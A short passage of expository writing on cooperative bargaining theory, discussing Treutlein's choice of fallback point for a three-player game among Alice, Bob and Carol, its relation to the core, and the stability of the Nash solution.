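Treutlein's alternative takes into account that Alice and Bob may cooperate at Carol's expense, but not how much they gain by it. The last fallback accounts for both. All three players together could improve on it, but no smaller group could make all its members better off. The Nash solution that starts from this fallback is better for everyone, so smaller groups still have no reason to break away. Treutlein notes that the Nash solution is also stable whenever the fallback is in the core. But there may be many suitable fallbacks that divide the gains very differently. The parties would have to agree on one before they could apply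 the Nash solution, and Treutlein leaves open how they should choose.
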